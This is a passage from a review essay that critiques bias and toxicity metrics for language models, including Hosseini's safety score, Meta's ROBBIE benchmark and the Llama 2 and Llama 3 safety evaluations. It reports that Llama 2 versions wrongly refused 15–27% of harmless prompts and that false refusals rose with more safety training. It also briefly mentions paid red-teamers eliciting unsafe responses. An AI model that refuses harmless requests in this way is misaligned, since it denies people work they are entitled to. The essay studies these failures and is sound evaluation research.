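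The team also compared the safety score for women with existing measures of gender bias. Causal mediation analysis (CMA) uses the WinoGender and WinoBias datasets to measure how changes to a prompt shift a model between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical pronouns for a job. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) explains that the StereoSet score measures preference for stereotypical over anti-stereotypical associations. Higher values are worse on both measures, whereas a higher safety score is better.

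| Measure | A higher value means | Correlation, BERT-type models | Correlation, GPT-type models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA, WinoGender | more bias | −0.55 | 0.20 |
| CMA, WinoBias | more bias | −0.53 | 0.15 |
| StereoSet | more stereotyping | −0.91 | not given |
| Regard | more respect | not given | 0.11 |

The safety score runs in the opposite direction to the other measures, so a correlation of −0.91 is strong agreement, with higher safety scores going with less stereotyping. Hosseini and colleagues treat the negative correlations as disagreement, and suggest that the other measures capture stereotyping while theirs captures toxicity. They present the positive correlations with CMA as support for the score, but these indicate slight disagreement. With at most seven GPT-type models, correlations that small could easily be chance.

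The paper's best evidence for the safety score is its agreement with StereoSet, but that agreement may reflect how well models predict language rather than how safe they are. A model that predicts language badly makes more random choices, which would push its StereoSet result towards the balanced 50% and its safety score towards 0.5.

Hosseini and colleagues also found that the safety score correlated only weakly with two implicit-hate classifiers, and concluded that such classifiers miss the implicit toxicity in their data. The weak correlations don't show this. The classifiers score the text that models write, so a classifier can work well on a set of sentences and still rank models differently from the safety score. Hartvigsen and colleagues had trained one of the two, a version of RoBERTa, on ToxiGen itself. In their test on sentences that people had rated, it ranked a toxic sentence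 above a harmless one about 93% of the time.

### Later use, and whether likelihood predicts behaviour

Hosseini and colleagues list several limitations. GPT-3 wrote the sentences, the raters may have been biased, and the data is in English and omits overlapping identities such as Black women. They also warn that the score may not apply to other uses of a model, because harm depends on context and the task.

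Microsoft used the score again within months. Li, Bubeck and colleagues (2023), in *Textbooks Are All You Need II*, calculated it on the same 6,541 sentences for phi-1.5, a small model trained mostly on synthetic, textbook-style text. They also wrote 86 provocative prompts and graded the replies by hand. Phi-1.5 failed on 34, compared with 50 for Falcon-7B and 54 for Llama 2 7B. Li and colleagues point out that a base model like phi-1.5 has to complete a leading prompt somehow, whereas a chat model can refuse it. The safety score can't measure refusals, because the model doesn't write any replies when the score is calculated.

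In *BeanCounter* (2024), the likelihood score and the generated text both improved after further training of phi-1.5 and another small model, Pythia-1.4B, on business documents. The toxicity of the models' output fell by 18–33%. Safety scores rose by 6–21% for Pythia, and by 3–7% for phi-1.5 except for four groups. This is encouraging, but results from two small base models are weak evidence about chatbots.

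Recent studies of other likelihood measures disagree, and the strongest support for these measures comes from researchers at Apple. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two people, such as a nurse or a doctor, a pronoun referred to. They compared the option with the higher probability with the answer the model gave when prompted. Across 40 occupations, gender bias on the two tests had a correlation of at least 0.94 in each of four instruction-tuned models. For other traits the correlations were sometimes weaker, as low as 0.42 for nationality. Both tests used the same questions and the same measure, which makes agreement more likely. The gender result also concerns which jobs a given model stereotypes, whereas the safety score is mainly used to rank models.

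The link is much weaker when the task changes. Felkner, Lim and May (2025), in *Textual Entailment and Token Probability as Bias Evaluation Metrics*, used stereotypes about LGBTQ people to compare sentence probabilities with a test of whether a model infers a stereotype from a person's identity. One measure never explained more than a third of the variation in the other. Extra training to reduce bias improved the probability score of RoBERTa's base version from 69 to 54, where 50 is ideal, but worsened its inference score from 73 to 78. The inference measures also often gave conflicting results, so Felkner and colleagues advise combining methods. They tested BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, which are from the same generation as the models in the 2023 paper.

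*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) asked eight newer chat models to link Chilean surnames to social status, then to assess otherwise identical applicants for jobs, fellowships and legal aid. Gemini 3.6 Flash assigned elite surnames a probability of high status 62 percentage points higher than common ones, but its decisions hardly changed. Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decisions was 0.20, too weak to distinguish from zero with so few models. The study shows that a chat model can state a strong association that hardly affects its decisions, but it is only indirect evidence about likelihood scores because the models gave these associations in reply to a prompt.

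None of these three experiments used the safety score itself. A chatbot's written output is the more direct evidence, and *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) describes measures based on generated text as generally the most reliable. However, *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (2025) notes criticism of the outside models that often judge the text.

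## Bias and toxicity tests at Meta

Hosseini's next project on harm, *ROBBIE* (Esiobu, Tan and colleagues, 2023), judged only the text that models write, whereas the safety score can be calculated without any generated text. *ROBBIE* compared six sets of prompts on 16 models from five families: GPT-2, OPT, BlenderBot 3, BLOOM and LLaMA. The team excluded models trained on human feedback because they thought such training might hide bias instead of removing it.

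Hosseini is the third of ten authors, all at Meta, and the paper doesn't describe what each of them did. Some had helped build the paper's materials. Eric Michael Smith, Eleonora Presani and Adina Williams had worked on HolisticBias, a large list of identity terms, and Smith and Megan Ung on BlenderBot 3. The other authors are David Esiobu, Xiaoqing Tan, Yuchen Zhang, Jude Fernandes and Jane Dwivedi-Yu.

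### Six sets of prompts

In each test, a model continues a prompt and a classifier labels the continuation.

| Prompt set | Prompts | Source of the prompts | What the classifier looks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts | 77,272 | Web pages | Toxicity (Perspective API) |
| BOLD | 23,674 | Wikipedia | Toxicity (ToxiGen classifier) |
| ToxiGen v2 | 431 | GPT-3 | Toxicity (ToxiGen classifier) |
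| AdvPromptSet | 199,403 | Wikipedia and online discussions | Toxicity (ToxiGen classifier) |
| Regard | 60 | Templates | Negative regard |
| HolisticBiasR | 214,460 | Templates | Negative regard |

ToxiGen v2 comes from the version Hosseini filtered for her earlier paper, and the team used only its benign sentences. RealToxicityPrompts has no demographic labels, so it measures toxicity but not bias. The other five datasets together cover 12 demographic axes, including race, religion, disability and occupation. Only HolisticBiasR covers age, body type, class and culture.

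Regard is the respect or disrespect that a text shows towards a group. The original Regard set has templates such as "The woman worked as", which a model might complete with "a respected surgeon" or "a thief". The team made HolisticBiasR, one of the two new sets, by putting more than 700 HolisticBias terms into these templates, giving prompts such as "The Catholic grandmother worked as".

Results depend heavily on which term is used for a group, so a ranking of terms should not be read as a ranking of groups. For the largest OPT model, "Latine" is among the five race and ethnicity terms with the least negative regard, while "Latina" is among the five with the most. Short forms such as "pan" usually score better than words ending in "-sexual", perhaps partly because "pan" is also the word for a cooking pot.

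The other new set, AdvPromptSet, consists of real sentences. The team collected words linked to toxicity and bias, added synonyms, and searched two public collections of online comments for sentences containing any of them. The sentences have 24 kinds of identity label, so testers can examine combinations of identities. When a toxic prompt had the labels "transgender" and "homosexual", the largest GPT-2 model, GPT2-XL, wrote a toxic continuation 64% of the time, compared with 50% for toxic prompts labelled "female" and "homosexual". Esiobu and colleagues describe the 64% figure as a significant increase, but it comes from only 44 prompts, and a gap of this size could be due to chance.

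Among the combinations of race and gender, "Asian" and "female" had the highest rate of toxic continuations after toxic prompts (59%) and the lowest after benign ones (7%). The labels apply to whole sentences, so "Asian" and "female" may describe two different people.

Larger models often produced more negative text. On AdvPromptSet, the share of toxic outputs rose from 12.9% for the smallest GPT-2 model to 17.7% for the largest. Comparisons between model families are less reliable, because the team used one set of generation settings for GPT-2 and BLOOM and another, which allows more varied text, for OPT and BlenderBot 3. When they ran LLaMA with both, its toxicity rate on RealToxicityPrompts was 0.79% with the GPT-2 settings and 1.74% with the OPT settings.

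### How BiasScore works

To turn these outputs into a measure of bias, the team first calculated a negative rate for each subgroup. If subgroup s has K prompts,

PrNeg(s) = (1/K) Σ y_j, summed over j = 1, …, K,

where y_j is 1 if the classifier labels the continuation of prompt j as toxic or as showing negative regard, and 0 otherwise. The background rate B is the same calculation over every prompt in the set, whatever the subgroup.

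The rate for a subgroup with few prompts is uncertain, so the team estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping. A program draws K results at random from a subgroup's K results, putting each one back before the next draw, and calculates the rate. It repeats this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the rates form a confidence interval. BiasScore is the percentage of subgroups whose interval has an upper end above B, and Esiobu and colleagues consider a score of zero ideal.

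Suppose the background rate is 3% and two subgroups each get negative outputs for 2% of their prompts. The subgroup with 100 prompts counts toward the BiasScore because the upper end of its interval is about 5%. The subgroup with 10,000 prompts doesn't, because its upper end is only about 2.3%. A high BiasScore can therefore mean that many subgroups have few prompts.

A deeper problem, which more data wouldn't fix, is that a subgroup counts unless the data show that its rate is below average. With ten subgroups of 10,000 prompts each, a model whose true rate of negative outcomes is 3% for all ten would score close to 100%, because nearly all the intervals would include the background rate. A second model, with a rate of 2% for nine subgroups and 12% for the tenth, would have the same background rate of 3%. Only the tenth subgroup would count, so this model would score 10% and look far better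 than the one that treats every subgroup alike.

The team deliberately avoided a strict standard of equality because they wanted to limit bad outcomes for every group. The score doesn't serve that aim here, since the second model has the highest rate for any subgroup, at 12% against 3% for the first. The team also recommends tracking this highest rate, which would reveal the problem, and BiasScore is hard to interpret without it.

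If a subgroup has no negative outputs, every resample also has none, so the upper end of its interval is zero and it can't count towards the BiasScore, however few prompts it has. This matters for BOLD, where toxic outputs are rare. GPT2-XL wrote toxic text for only 0.35% of BOLD prompts, about 83 in total, yet its BiasScore was 72%, or 18 of 25 subgroups. Esiobu and colleagues take such results as a sign that bias can be prominent even when toxicity is low. This is true of at least one subgroup, Islam, whose interval of 0.9% to 11.1% is entirely above the background rate, though too wide to show how large the gap is. The 72% figure doesn't show how many of the other 17 subgroups also have intervals entirely above the background rate and how many have too little data.

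Each model's overall BiasScore is also weak because it depends mostly on one set of templates. The score weights the sets by their number of subgroups, and the published percentages imply that 774 of the 843 subgroups come from HolisticBiasR.

### Attempts to reduce bias

The team tried three remedies that leave the model itself unchanged:

- **Prompting** puts an instruction to avoid bias and toxicity before the text. The team wrote a few instructions by hand, had a GPT-3 model revise them, and kept the best ones over ten rounds.
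- **Self-debiasing** first tells the model that the text is rude or disrespectful, to find out which words this makes likely. It then lowers the probability of those words in the real continuation.
- **Adversarial triggering** searches for a string of tokens that steers a model away from negative text when placed before the prompt. It can need a lot of computing power, so the team tried it only on GPT2-XL.

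Self-debiasing worked best for GPT2-XL, cutting negative outputs by an average of 46% across the six sets. For the largest BlenderBot 3, which is more than 100 times bigger, prompting worked best, cutting them by an average of 28%. The team suggests that larger models are better at following an instruction and harder to steer by adjusting word probabilities, but this is a guess based on only two models, which also differ in their training data.

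The table has the results of self-debiasing on the five sets with demographic labels, before and after.

| Prompt set | GPT2-XL, negative outputs | GPT2-XL, BiasScore | BlenderBot 3, negative outputs | BlenderBot 3, BiasScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOLD | 0.35% → 0.10% | 72% → 44% | 0.57% → 1.60% | 72% → 88% |
| ToxiGen v2 | 11.9% → 6.3% | 71% → 64% | 19.3% → 17.9% | 64% → 71% |
| AdvPromptSet | 17.7% → 10.4% | 75% → 71% | 29.0% → 26.0% | 75% → 83% |
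| Regard | 25.1% → 18.5% | 67% → 67% | 34.6% → 33.1% | 50% → 50% |
| HolisticBiasR | 18.5% → 13.9% | 67% → 64% | 29.7% → 33.0% | 79% → 95% |

BlenderBot's BiasScore rose on four of the five sets with self-debiasing, which seems to have made the model less fair, though some of the rise may come from smaller samples. The method was slow, and the team used a random 10% of the prompts for some of the BlenderBot runs. A smaller sample widens the intervals, so more subgroups can count toward the score. For example, if the background is 3%, a subgroup with a rate of 2.5% has an upper end of about 2.8% with 10,000 prompts and about 3.5% with 1,000, so it counts only in the smaller sample.

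The published intervals suggest which runs were partial. On AdvPromptSet, the interval for prompts about Muslims grew from 1.5 to 4.6 points wide, about as much as expected if only a tenth of the data were used. On HolisticBiasR, the interval for the worst-scoring term, "a Mormon", runs from 100% to 100%, as it would if the term had only one prompt and the reply was negative. Sample size probably explains part of the rise on these two sets. It explains the rise on ToxiGen v2 poorly, because the intervals there stayed about as wide as before, but that rise amounts to one subgroup out of 14.

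The BOLD run was probably a full one, because its interval for atheism matches one from a full run of a BLOOM model. The rise on BOLD may come from a drop in the number of subgroups with no toxic outputs, since toxicity nearly tripled. The same mechanism could explain GPT2-XL's large improvement on BOLD, since only about 24 toxic outputs remained after self-debiasing.

Human raters were more positive about BlenderBot. They found stereotypes in 27% of its original outputs and in 24% after either prompting or self-debiasing, but with about 500 outputs per version, the three-point difference could be chance. The raters also answered a different question, whether a text contains a stereotype about any group, so a model could improve on their measure while its BiasScore got worse. Their judgements of regard are more informative. Prompting cut the share of outputs with negative regard from 23%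 to 13%, a statistically significant drop that is consistent with the classifier's results. Self-debiasing cut it only to 20%, which was not significant.

Prompting therefore seems the better choice for BlenderBot, but it raised the perplexity of the model's text, as measured by a GPT-3 model, from 11.0 to about 14.4, which suggests less natural writing.

### Training data and the limits of the tests

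The team also looked for causes of bias in four text collections often used to train language models. In the largest, taken from Common Crawl's archive of web pages, 48% of documents contain "he" or a related pronoun and 27% contain "she" or a related one, but "female" appears in more documents than "male". Esiobu and colleagues suggest that writers treat men as the default and mention gender more often when the person is a woman.

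They found no strong link between how unevenly terms appear in the data and how biased models are. The test was weak because it compared only four demographic axes and used bias results from models trained on other data. In their conclusion, they suggest the scarcity of terms for gender and sexual minorities may increase bias against LGBTQ people, which is plausible but goes beyond what they tested.

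ROBBIE's results also depend on the classifiers. If a classifier tends to mistake harmless text about Muslims for abuse, a fair model will look biased against Muslims. The regard classifier's developers report an accuracy of 84%, but its negative labels on BlenderBot's outputs had a correlation of only 0.46 with human judgements. Esiobu and colleagues accept that neither toxicity classifier is an absolute standard. They add that all the prompts are in English, that ratings by people in the United States may not hold elsewhere, and that crowdworkers may miss what is harmful to groups they don't belong to. They also warn that developers might treat any fixed set of tests as a complete list of harms.

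### Llama 2 and the near-zero score

Seven of ROBBIE's ten authors, including Hosseini, also worked on Llama 2, a family of models that Meta released in July 2023. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) lists her as a contributor, a category below core contributor, and doesn't describe her task. Touvron and colleagues measured toxicity with the ToxiGen classifier and her filtered version of ToxiGen.

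| Model size | Base model, toxic outputs | Chat model, toxic outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 21.25% | 0.00% |
| 13B | 26.10% | 0.00% |
| 34B | 21.19% | 0.02% |
| 70B | 24.60% | 0.01% |

The base models were no less toxic than their competitors. Touvron and colleagues suspect this is because they chose not to filter toxic text out of the training data. They wanted the models to be useful for tasks such as detecting hate speech, and they worried that heavy filtering could remove text about some groups.

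The base results also provide a rough check on the safety score, because both use the same filtered sentences. For the 70B model, the toxic share was 31% for prompts about women, 31% for Jewish people and 17% for people with physical disabilities. The safety score was among the lowest for women, which is consistent with these results, but it was also among the lowest for people with physical disabilities and highest for Jewish people, which is not. The models tested differ, so this doesn't refute the score, but it is another reason not to use it to decide which groups need attention.

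Fine-tuning almost eliminated toxic replies to these prompts. The 70B chat model's only rate above zero was 0.16%, or about one reply in 640, for prompts about women. Falcon's 7B instruction-tuned model produced toxic outputs 7.89% of the time. With rates this close to zero, the test can no longer distinguish the Llama 2 chat models from one another or show which groups a model treats worse.

A model could score zero on the toxicity benchmark by refusing every prompt. Touvron and colleagues found that versions of Llama 2 wrongly refused 15–27% of 210 harmless prompts chosen to look dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas crack" recipe, and that wrongful refusals increased with more safety training. They point out that such benchmarks were mostly designed for base models and may miss deliberate attacks and harm that builds up over a conversation. When they paid people to attack the 7B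 model, each person still found about 0.45 prompts per hour that drew unsafe responses from the improved version.

Differences between groups can also remain when toxicity disappears. Touvron and colleagues used BOLD to measure sentiment on a scale from −1 to 1. For the 7B base model, average sentiment ranged from 0.27 for European Americans to 0.43 for Hispanic and Latino Americans. After fine-tuning, it ranged from 0.40 for European Americans to 0.55 for Asian Americans. Every group's score rose, but the gap between the highest and lowest only narrowed from 0.16 to 0.15. Some of that gap may come from the Wikipedia prompts, because the sentiment score covers the prompt as well as the model's text.

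### Llama 3

Hosseini had a larger part in Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) lists her as a core contributor, meaning she worked on it for at least two thirds of the project. Again, the paper doesn't describe individual tasks.

For safety training, they focused on the violation rate, which is how often a model's response breaks a safety policy, and the false refusal rate, which is how often it refuses a harmless request. The main weakness of a near-zero toxicity score is that a model can get one by refusing everything, but such a model would have a high false refusal rate. Neither overall rate shows whether the errors affect some groups more than others, which ROBBIE set out to measure. Outsiders also can't repeat the tests, because the prompts are internal to Meta and the competing systems are anonymous. The ROBBIE team did release its code.

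Grattafiori and colleagues found that safety training in English did not readily transfer to other languages, so they had to collect safety data for each language. Hosseini's 2020 work with Zhao had shown that gender bias persisted after transfer from English to Spanish. A developer who trains a model mainly in English may therefore pass on its bias to other languages without the protection of safety training.

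Meta researchers tested the speech version of Llama 3 on the public dataset MuTox by counting how often a safe spoken prompt led to a toxic reply. For the 70B model, this happened 0.68% of the time in English and 2.00% on average across 21 languages.
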